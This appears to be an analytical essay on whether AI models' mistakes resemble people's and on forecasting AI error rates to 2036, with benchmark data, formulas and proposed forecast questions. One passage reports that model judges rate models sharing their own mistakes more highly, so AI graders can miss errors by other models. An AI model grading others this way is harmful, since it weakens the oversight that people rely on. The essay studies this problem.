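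Averaging could explain most of the gap between the correlation of 0.3 in one study and 0.89 in the other. Suppose that 30% of the variation in difficulty depends on the kind of question, that people and a model find the same kinds hard, and that everything else about a question affects them in unrelated ways. The correlation across individual questions would then be 0.30. Averaging over groups of 20 questions of the same kind would cancel most of the unrelated variation and raise the correlation to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7/20), or about 0.90.

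The figures from individual scenes support this explanation. When Studdiford and Lupyan changed only the object in a scene, such as coffee or stew, the correlation between people and Gemma 4 12B was 0.40, much closer to the result for the grid puzzles than to 0.89.

People who check AI output can use a weakness that models share with humans on a kind of question to decide where to look harder, but it doesn't help much in guessing which answers of that kind are wrong. Judging by the grid puzzles, the errors they find there will often be understandable, such as a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

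### Whether models share each other's mistakes

Models' errors could also become more similar to one another without becoming more like people's. *Beyond accuracy*, the 2020 vision study, found this pattern among image-recognition networks, and two 2025 studies found signs of it in language models.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

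| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if all wrong options were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But pairs of accurate models also agreed more than pairs of less accurate ones, even after the researchers accounted for company and design.

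*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Error consistency counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even if they differ. The researchers designed a version that counts only matching answers as agreement and also uses the probabilities that models give to each option. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models that had been further trained to follow instructions.

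The 33% baseline that Kim and colleagues used makes the agreement look more surprising than it is, because wrong options are seldom equally tempting. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of wrong answers and the others 15% each, two unrelated solvers who both answer wrongly will agree 54% of the time, which is close to the 60% on Helm.

Faulty answer keys could also partly explain why more accurate models share more of their mistakes. Suppose 2% of the official answers are wrong and all good models give the true answer to those questions. Correct answers marked wrong would then make up 5% of the recorded mistakes of a model that misses 40% of the test, and 25% for a model that misses 8%. The more accurate model would share nearly all of these false errors with other strong models.

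Neither study compared the models' wrong answers with people's. Exam writers pick wrong options that tempt students, so two models that choose the same one may both be making a common human mistake. Researchers would have to record which wrong option people choose most often to find out whether models are converging on each other's errors instead of human ones.

Mistakes that models share cause practical problems whether or not people make them too, because companies increasingly use one model to grade another. Goel and colleagues found that model judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, since a judge that makes the same mistake will mark it as correct.

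### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Some AI errors appear on one attempt and not on the next, which fits Schneier and Sanders's description of AI errors as coming at seemingly random times. Many others recur on every attempt.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split models' errors into these two parts. They wanted to know whether powerful systems would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting inconsistently, but the method applies to any wrong answer. They asked each question at least 30 times and used the statistical identity

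error = bias² + variance

Bias measures systematic error, which is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures random error, which is how much the model's answers differ from one another. The simplest version of this calculation, which the researchers used for programming tests, scores a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. If a model always fails a test, its error is 1 and all of it is systematic. If it fails two times in ten, its average score is 0.8 and its error is 0.2. The systematic part is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, and the random part is the remaining 0.16, so 80% of the error is random.

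The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Errors were more random on questions where the models reasoned for longer. These questions were also harder, but even on the same question, a model's answers varied more when it happened to reason for longer than usual, although its accuracy was about the same. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget made errors slightly less random for every model except Sonnet 4.

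Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As model size increased, the remaining errors on easy questions became more systematic, while on the hardest questions a larger share of them seemed to be random, though this second trend was noisy.

Only the result for easy questions bears on characteristic mistakes. If the mistakes that remain on easy questions are increasingly the same each time, combining several answers will fix fewer of them, because it corrects only random errors. The evidence is limited, however, because the questions came from the MMLU exam, the researchers judged difficulty by how long a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters reasoned, and they tested no larger model.

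Newer models show no such shift on simpler questions. GPT-5.5 made far fewer errors than GPT-5 on the students' questions in *Blind-Spots-Bench*, but about 62% of each model's errors came from questions it missed on all four attempts.

In visual tasks, most errors by the newest systems seem to be systematic. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, asked models to count objects, draw boxes around them and find the right place to click on a screen. The researchers asked each question twice and treated disagreement between the answers as a sign of error. This exposed only 17% of the errors by OpenAI's GPT-6.1, which suggests that it usually made the same mistake again.

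Results from voting are similar. On 600 screens, GPT-6.1 missed the right place to click 13.7% of the time, even with a second, zoomed-in look. If the misses had been independent across attempts, a majority vote over three attempts would have cut the rate to about 5% or less, but it fell only to 12.7%.

Shi and colleagues also found a counting error that models make repeatedly. Shown a picture with 173 shapes of five types, GPT-6.1 listed all 173 correctly, then gave totals for the five types that added up to 188. Across 50 such pictures, it wrote 20 perfect lists but gave wrong totals for 19 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote 39 perfect lists and gave wrong totals for all of them. A person might well lose count of 173 shapes, but could count the entries in a correct list. These models didn't use the information they had, as when a model answers "walk" despite having the information that the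 car has to be at the car wash. The error is so regular that it is easy to fix. Counting the list with a few lines of code instead of trusting the stated totals removed 71–84% of the counting error.

A different model was a better check than a second call to the same model. A cheaper model flagged 61% of GPT-6.1's misses, although it also flagged more answers overall. So the convergence that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found on exams is far from complete, at least for visual tasks in late 2026. A plain vote among three different models still missed 12.3% of the click targets, but adding a step that scored and compared the candidate answers reduced this to 9.3%.

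The people in Studdiford and Lupyan's study repeated their errors too, so systematic error is not itself a sign that a machine is unlike us. Users can learn where to expect systematic errors, such as in a model's totals, but they can't learn when a random error will occur.

### How training might change the errors

How human-like models' errors are by 2036 depends partly on how developers train the models. Some features of training should make errors more human-like and others less so, and the studies above provide a rough test of each.

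Models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they should pick up the associations that mislead people. Gemma 4 12B fits this account, since the parts of the model that responded to irrelevant details were the ones that made its answers resemble people's. The same weaknesses appeared across most of the 46 models. But learning from human text can also produce errors that people seldom make, because a model can learn an association without learning what stops people from acting on it. For example, people usually walk to places nearby, so a model may suggest walking to a nearby car wash, whereas an attentive adult would probably notice that the car has to come too.

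Limited resources may also make people's and models' errors alike. People stop looking for a better rule when the search takes too much effort, and a model with little room to reason does something similar. In support of this, GPT-OSS-120B's wrong rules became less simplified as its reasoning effort rose. The results also suggest that the likeness depends on the effort setting. On the larger set of puzzles, people's wrong rules were about 14 percentage points shorter than editing alone would explain. For models, the figure ranged from 12 points for Qwen3.5-27B to 29 points for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, so a model with little room to reason seems to simplify more than a person does. If computing keeps getting cheaper, developers can relax this limit for models, but people's limits will remain. Shared limits are therefore a weak reason to expect models' errors to keep becoming more like ours.

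Training on checkable answers should make models' errors less human-like. When developers reward a model for correct mathematics or working code, it gains nothing by making the mistakes a person would, and it can use any method that gets the right answer. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, both trained to reason, were more accurate than people on the everyday scenes and less like them. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that better post-training could explain the higher accuracy. But Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B are also reasoning models, and the form of their errors on grid puzzles was hard to distinguish from people's. To isolate the effect of training on checkable answers, researchers would have to test one model before and after it, on questions with a record of individual people's responses.

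The effect may also differ between subjects, because a program can check whether a grid is right but not whether the stew gets warmer. For everyday questions, developers depend more on human text and human ratings, which favour the answer most people would give. But skills learned on checkable problems seem to carry over to everyday ones, since DeepSeek-R1 followed the answer key on everyday scenes far more often than people did.

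The last argument is that a model's errors must become less human-like once it is more accurate than people. This is partly true by definition, since a model can't share errors it no longer makes. But a forecast also has to consider whether its remaining errors occur where people fail too. On the grid puzzles, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy rose from 25% to 72% as its reasoning effort increased, passing the human level. If higher accuracy made the model and people differ more on which puzzles were hard, the correlation between their difficulty rankings should have fallen. It stayed weak at every effort setting, between 0.30 and 0.34.

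A correlation over all puzzles is still an indirect measure of this. A more direct measure would compare how often people miss the questions that a strong model misses with how often they miss questions in general. Both 2026 studies collected the answers needed for that comparison, but their papers report correlations instead.

Developers also train models on answers written by other models, which could spread one system's mistakes to many. Goel and colleagues found stronger similarity among instruction-tuned models, which is consistent with this, though they had only preliminary evidence about the cause. It is unclear whether this training will make models' mistakes more human-like. If the mistakes that spread are common human ones, models will become more like each other and more like us. If they are less human, such as a wrong total under a perfect list, a person who counts the entries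 will catch them, but a second model may report the same wrong total.

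## Turning the evidence into a ten-year forecast

A forecaster can turn these results into numbers for 2036 in six steps: choose a quantity, fit a trend, set an error floor, allow for new kinds of failure, state a range, and write a question that someone can later resolve. The first two steps take a few minutes but don't produce a credible forecast.

### The trend on SimpleBench

SimpleBench has the longest series of comparable scores on everyday questions, so its record score is a convenient quantity to start with. The trend is easier to see in errors than in scores. A rise from 98% to 99% looks small, but it halves the number of wrong answers. If developers remove roughly the same share of the remaining errors every year, the error rate has a constant halving time:

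halving time = time elapsed ÷ log₂ (earlier error rate ÷ later error rate)

The lowest recorded error rate fell from 58.3% in September 2024 (o1-preview) to 18.1% in June 2026 (Claude Fable). This 3.22-fold drop equals 1.69 halvings in 21 months, or one every 12.4 months.

The result depends somewhat on which scores the forecaster uses. Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 gives 12 months, and fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all ten record error rates gives 11. Using only the last seven months of the series, from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable, gives about 18 months. This longer figure could reflect the start of a slowdown or just the gap between two releases.

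Claude Fable's 81.9% is the latest confirmed record. If the unverified 86.6% that Tabbit lists for Claude Fable 5.1 is right, the halving time since o1-preview is 11.3 months. Either way, a year is a fair estimate of the halving time so far.

If the error rate keeps halving every year, it will be 1,024 times lower in ten years. Claude Fable's 18.1% would become 0.018% in June 2036, or about one wrong answer in 5,700. SimpleBench collects only 1,065 answers from each model (213 questions, five times each), so most models with that error rate would finish without a single error. But if just one of the 213 official answers is wrong, a model that always answers correctly will be marked wrong all five times on that question, giving it a measured error rate of 0.47%, more than 25 times the forecast.

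### Adding an error floor

A better formula includes the error floor, the error rate that a perfect system would still record because of wrong keys and ambiguous questions:

e(t) = f + (e₀ − f) · 2^(−t/h)

Here e(t) is the error rate t years into the forecast, e₀ is the initial error rate, f is the error floor, and h is the halving time in years. Only the part of the error rate above the floor, initially e₀ − f, keeps halving.

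The table applies the formula to SimpleBench, starting from 18.1% in June 2026. The floors are invented.

| | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor, halving every year | 4.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| Floor of 2%, halving every year | 6.0% | 3.0% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Floor of 2%, halving every two years | 10.1% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Floor of 5%, halving every year | 8.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |

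With a 2% floor and a halving time of one year, the floor makes up half of the measured error after three years and nearly all of it after six. The forecast for 2036 therefore depends more on the floor than on whether progress slows. Doubling the halving time adds only half a percentage point, while raising the floor from 2% to 5% adds three points.

A forecaster can't determine the floor from past scores. A curve with no floor and a halving time of 12.4 months passes exactly through the scores of o1-preview and Claude Fable, and so does a curve with a 5% floor and a halving time of 10.4 months. Their forecasts for 2036 differ by a factor of more than 200.

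Claude Fable's record score suggests that the floor on SimpleBench is no higher than about 18%, and the unverified score for Fable 5.1 would lower that limit to about 13%. The nine people's average error of 16.3% is little help in estimating the floor, because some of their errors were ordinary slips. Someone would have to check the questions to get a closer estimate.

### Finding the floor by re-marking

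Physicists did this for six physics tests in September 2026. Ansari, Sun and colleagues had noticed that models scored badly on these tests even though physicists found the same models very capable in their own work (*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, 2026). Faculty and graduate researchers at Yale and elsewhere therefore reviewed questions from their own subfields. They first judged whether each question had a definite answer and whether the official answer was correct. If both were true, they judged whether the model or the marking system had made the mistake.

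The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge.

| Test | Flawed question or key | Right answer marked wrong | Model's own error | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
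| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| CritPt | 21 | Unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | Unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |

Only 19 of the 308 cases, or 6%, were the model's own errors. Some of the faults in the other cases were very small. One PHYBench problem was to find the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), which equals the official answer of (√6/18)P, but the marking program gave it no credit. A CritPt question required an energy but didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four.

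The rise in scores still overstates the correction on most of the tests. For HLE-Physics, the experts reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs, then dropped the 86 flawed ones from the test's 202 questions. If a model scored zero on those 86, dropping them would by itself raise its score from 47.3% to 82.3%, more than the whole reported gain. Such a review would also miss wrong answers that the key counts as right. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after are not always on the same questions.

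CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and liquids, gives a cleaner comparison. The experts reviewed every question, repaired 29, dropped one, and used the same marking method before and after these changes. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate fell from 39.0% to 12.8%, so flaws in the test accounted for about 26 of the original 39 percentage points.

The floor is the share of answers that would be right but count as wrong, which can be much lower than the share of flawed questions. Thirty of the 50 questions had a flaw, but GPT-5.6 Sol matched the original key 61% of the time, so it must have given the expected answer to many of the flawed ones, perhaps by inferring which convention the writer had in mind.

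FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics, also needed large repairs. Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June 2026, according to oracore.dev's *18 AI benchmarks now rank GPT-5.5, Claude, Gemini* (2026). The update dealt with errors in 42% of all the problems, according to Epoch AI's page on the new version. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 98% on the hardest tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If more than 2% of the old version's answers were wrong, even a perfect system couldn't have scored 98% on it, so anyone forecasting that score before June would also have had to forecast the repairs.

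None of these floors necessarily applies to everyday questions. Careful experts can disagree about a convention in solid-state physics, but a question about melting ice cubes is less likely to cause that kind of disagreement. Ambiguity is probably the larger problem on everyday tests, as in the question about the stew on the table. Outsiders can't check SimpleBench's answer key because most of its questions are private.

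Re-marking also shows what the real errors look like. In one physics question, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the three numbers 48, 16 and 128, and was supposed to add them. On all four attempts it added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128 instead. Most adults could have added the three numbers correctly, though few could have found them.

### When the questions keep changing

The formula applies to a fixed test, but people keep asking new questions, and developers work hardest on the failures they already know about. A forecaster therefore needs a separate estimate for new questions.

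A recent Google test shows how quickly a fixed set of silly mistakes can become outdated. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started with errors that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions in the same spirit. Each starting question had to be simple, easy for people without special knowledge, and shocking if a leading model failed it. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries, in May or June 2026. The test has 544 questions with text or pictures, in groups of four close variants. In one, the model must count how many coffee mugs in a pictured row are not steaming.

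By November, the top five models got 96–98% right on a single attempt. Those scores are high partly because one unlucky wrong answer was enough for a question to be included. But when a model had to be right every time on every variant in a group, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the 12 models in one comparison scored 18.6%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than it did with text.

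Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) invites the public to submit, by 15 December, everyday questions that models still get wrong. If enough people find some, the next version of the test will be hard again, and its scores will be much like the first scores on the old version.

People could keep building tests out of easy questions that models fail for a long time, even as those failures become rarer. The Google researchers collected 321 starting questions. Collecting 321 failures takes about 6,400 tries if models fail 5% of the easy questions people try, and about 64,000 if they fail 0.5%. A small team would struggle to try 64,000 questions, but a public contest could do it easily. The best model at each failure rate could score close to zero on a newly collected test, even though the later model fails a tenth as often. A 2036 headline that "AI still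 fails this simple test" will therefore mean little unless it comes with the number of questions people had to try.

The same thing happens with harder tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, combines several tests into one index. In October it dropped three of them, removed questions from another because models had mastered them, and moved 60% of the index to tests with private questions or answers. The leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. A chart of the index across versions would show leading models staying well below the maximum score, largely because the company keeps replacing the tasks they can do. It now publishes a separate index meant for comparisons over time.

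Fast progress on a new test can also come partly from familiarity with its format. ARC Prize, which runs the grid puzzles, released a set of interactive games called ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when the best model scored under 1%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached about 30%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 was statistically tied with a rival, Kimi K3, and Anthropic's Fable 5. Opus 5 probably did get better at such games in general, but by less than the public test suggests.

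New models can also bring old faults back. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, a fault he thought models no longer had. That is one reviewer's impression, but in a measured example, GPT-6 Sol scored lower than its predecessor at recognising when a video can't settle a question.

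For questions that a panel has already checked, wrong keys should be rare. The forecaster can then replace the error floor with a rate of new failures, n:

e(t) = n + (e₀ − n) · 2^(−t/h)

Here n is the share of easy questions that models miss in ways that developers haven't yet dealt with. The two formulas have the same form, but f comes from bad questions and n from real mistakes. Correcting an answer key lowers f permanently, whereas developers can lower n only by making models that handle unfamiliar situations better. Nobody has measured n, but Google's contest could provide a first estimate if the organisers sorted the new failures into their existing 20 categories and counted the ones that didn't fit. The categories are broad, though, so the count would miss some new failures.

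### How earlier forecasts turned out

Published forecasts can show how wide a range should be, although few concern easy questions. One exception is Manifold's play-money market *In what year will AI achieve a score of 85% or higher*, where people bet on when a system will reach that score on SimpleBench. In October 2025, the market's headline estimate was 2033. If the score for Fable 5.1 is right, a system reached 85% in September 2026, about seven years sooner.

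The market was a poor source to begin with. In March 2026 it gave 12% to each year from 2025 to 2030 and slightly more to the two years after that. Hardly anyone can have been trading seriously, because 2025 was already over and the best score at its end, 76.4%, had ruled that year out.

Simple extrapolation would have done better. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the record error rate on SimpleBench fell from 72.5% to 37.6%, a halving time of 12.7 months. Continuing that trend gives an error rate of 15% (a score of 85%) in early November 2026, which would be only two months late. But this is one success over less than a year and a half, during which the error rate was still well above any plausible floor, so it doesn't show that the method works over ten years.

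Researchers can also be too optimistic. When Humanity's Last Exam appeared in January 2025, the best model scored 8.3%, and its creators wrote that a score above 50% by the end of the year was "plausible". The best score on 12 February 2026 was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Claude Fable 5, released in June, reached 53%. The milestone came about half a year late, although "plausible" may not count as a prediction.

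But that date reflects both what the models knew and errors in the answer key. The physics re-marking found a flaw in 86 of the 98 HLE-Physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. If the rest of the exam has even a fraction of those flaws, models knew enough to pass 50% earlier than the official scores show.

Some forecasts are hard to judge even after the date has passed. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, people scoring a survey of AI researchers disagreed about which forecasts had come true. Zach Stein-Perlman, of the research group AI Impacts, thought the milestones for sorting long lists and writing good Python code had not been met. AI systems could do both, but not with the kind of neural network the survey had specified. Another participant wanted to count speech transcription as a failure because the question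 seemed to require matching the best human transcribers.

### What a resolvable question has to settle

A forecast about AI mistakes can fail in the same way unless the wording covers a few dull details.

A model's score can depend on how the test treats refusals. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) describes tests of Claude Fable 5 in which an older model took over the questions that Fable 5 refused. With that help, Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions. When the testers counted the refusals as failures, it scored 56% and fell from second place to 94th.

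Another is the software around the model. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own tools for managing long sessions. OpenAI's announcement mentioned only the second figure. A question about whether the model would pass 90% could have resolved either way.

The wording also has to specify the system (the best one or the one most people use), the date, who does the marking, and what happens if nobody runs the test. The three questions below are meant to do this. Each has an 80% range, meaning that about eight in ten such ranges should contain the result. The ranges come from trying low, middle and high values in the formulas. Many of those values are guesses, so the ranges are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own values.

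### A fixed test

> What will be the lowest error rate, averaged over five runs, that any AI system records by 31 December 2036 on the 213 SimpleBench questions used in 2026? The runs must use the standard prompt and the 2026 answer key, and the system must have no internet access. Refusals count as errors. The question is void if nobody runs the full set after 2030.

An illustrative range is 1% to 8%, with 3% as the middle value. It assumes a floor between 1% and 7% and a halving time of one to two years. The forecast depends almost entirely on the floor. With a 3% floor, even a halving time of four years would add only about two and a half points.

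Checking the answer key would therefore change this forecast more than several years of new scores would. If reviewers found ten questions out of 213 on which a sensible answer counts as wrong, the floor would be 4.7% and the range could shrink to a couple of points around that. But a model that has memorised a leaked key will repeat the key's mistakes, so its error rate can fall below the floor, even close to zero. That result would settle the forecast question but would be weak evidence about common sense.

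### Newly written easy questions

In the second half of 2036, 100 writers each write 20 everyday text questions without trying them on an AI system. The test consists of the questions that at least 196 of 200 attentive adults answer correctly. Testers ask the AI assistant with the most weekly users each of these questions five times, at its default setting. The forecast question is what share of the assistant's answers will be wrong.

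The threshold is 196 out of 200 because a question with a true pass rate of 95% would reach it by luck only about 3% of the time. This is stricter than requiring 95% of the panel to pass, but looser than requiring all of 60 people to pass, which would throw out many good questions because of one person's slip.

An illustrative range for 2036 is 0.1% to 2%, with a central value of 0.5%. The starting value is 3%, because the top five models got 2–4% wrong on single attempts at Google's test. The match is rough. Google picked questions that models had failed, which makes 3% too high for ordinary easy questions, but it also tested the best models rather than the ones people get by default, which makes 3% too low. If the halving time is two years and the rate of new failures is 0.4%, the formula gives 0.5%. If they are five years and 1%, it gives 1.5%.

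The forecast is most sensitive to how products select between fast and slow modes and to n, which is a guess. Running the same exercise in 2027 would replace the starting value with a measured one, and running it again in 2029 would give a first indication of the trend.

A version with pictures needs a higher and wider range, perhaps 0.3% to 5%, because most of the errors on Google's test were visual.

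At an error rate of 0.5%, chatbots would still fail about ten of the writers' 2,000 questions. That is enough for a funny video, so people could still be laughing at chatbots in 2036 even if the forecast for this question is correct.

### How human-like the remaining errors are

> In 2036, researchers give the same assistant new questions of mixed difficulty. The average adult misses 20% of these questions. The researchers stop once the assistant has missed 200 questions whose answers experts have rechecked. What share of those 200 will the average adult also miss?

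This question uses shares because error consistency falls towards zero as a model approaches perfection, whatever its remaining errors look like. If the assistant's errors were unrelated to people's, the answer would be 20%. For comparison, two people who each miss 20% of the questions and have an error consistency of 0.4 will each miss about 52% of the questions that the other misses. A result near 52% would therefore mean that the assistant's errors overlap with people's about as much as another person's would.

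The silhouette results in *More Accurate, Less Human* give the forecast one starting point. The published figures imply that a typical person missed 28% of all silhouettes, but roughly 60–78% of those that recent leading models missed and about 63% of those that another person missed. On this measure, even Claude Opus 4.7 was close to another person, although its error consistency was far below the human ceiling. But its result is based on only about 15 missed silhouettes, and a high score on this task did little to predict how human-like a model was on others.

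For general questions, the forecast depends heavily on what share of the assistant's remaining errors are characteristic mistakes. Suppose people miss 3% of the questions on which the assistant makes a characteristic mistake, and 52% of the other questions it gets wrong. If a quarter of its errors are characteristic mistakes, people will miss 0.25 × 3% + 0.75 × 52%, or about 40%, of the questions it misses. If three quarters are, people will miss only about 15%, which is less than if their errors were unrelated to the assistant's. An illustrative range is 15% to 60%, with 40% in the middle.

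Training on human judgements could raise the result, while training on answers that a program can check could lower it. The mix of questions matters just as much, because a test with many simple questions gives more opportunities for absurd errors. The researchers would therefore have to choose the mix in advance and keep it the same in every round.

The measurement would also be expensive, because an assistant that is wrong 0.2% of the time has to answer about 100,000 questions to make 200 mistakes. Someone also has to take the first measurement soon, because a result of 40% in 2036 can't show whether errors have become more human-like without an earlier figure for comparison. Error consistency has risen and fallen between successive models without a clear direction, so a reasonable starting estimate is a 50% chance that the 2036 share will be higher than one measured in 2027.
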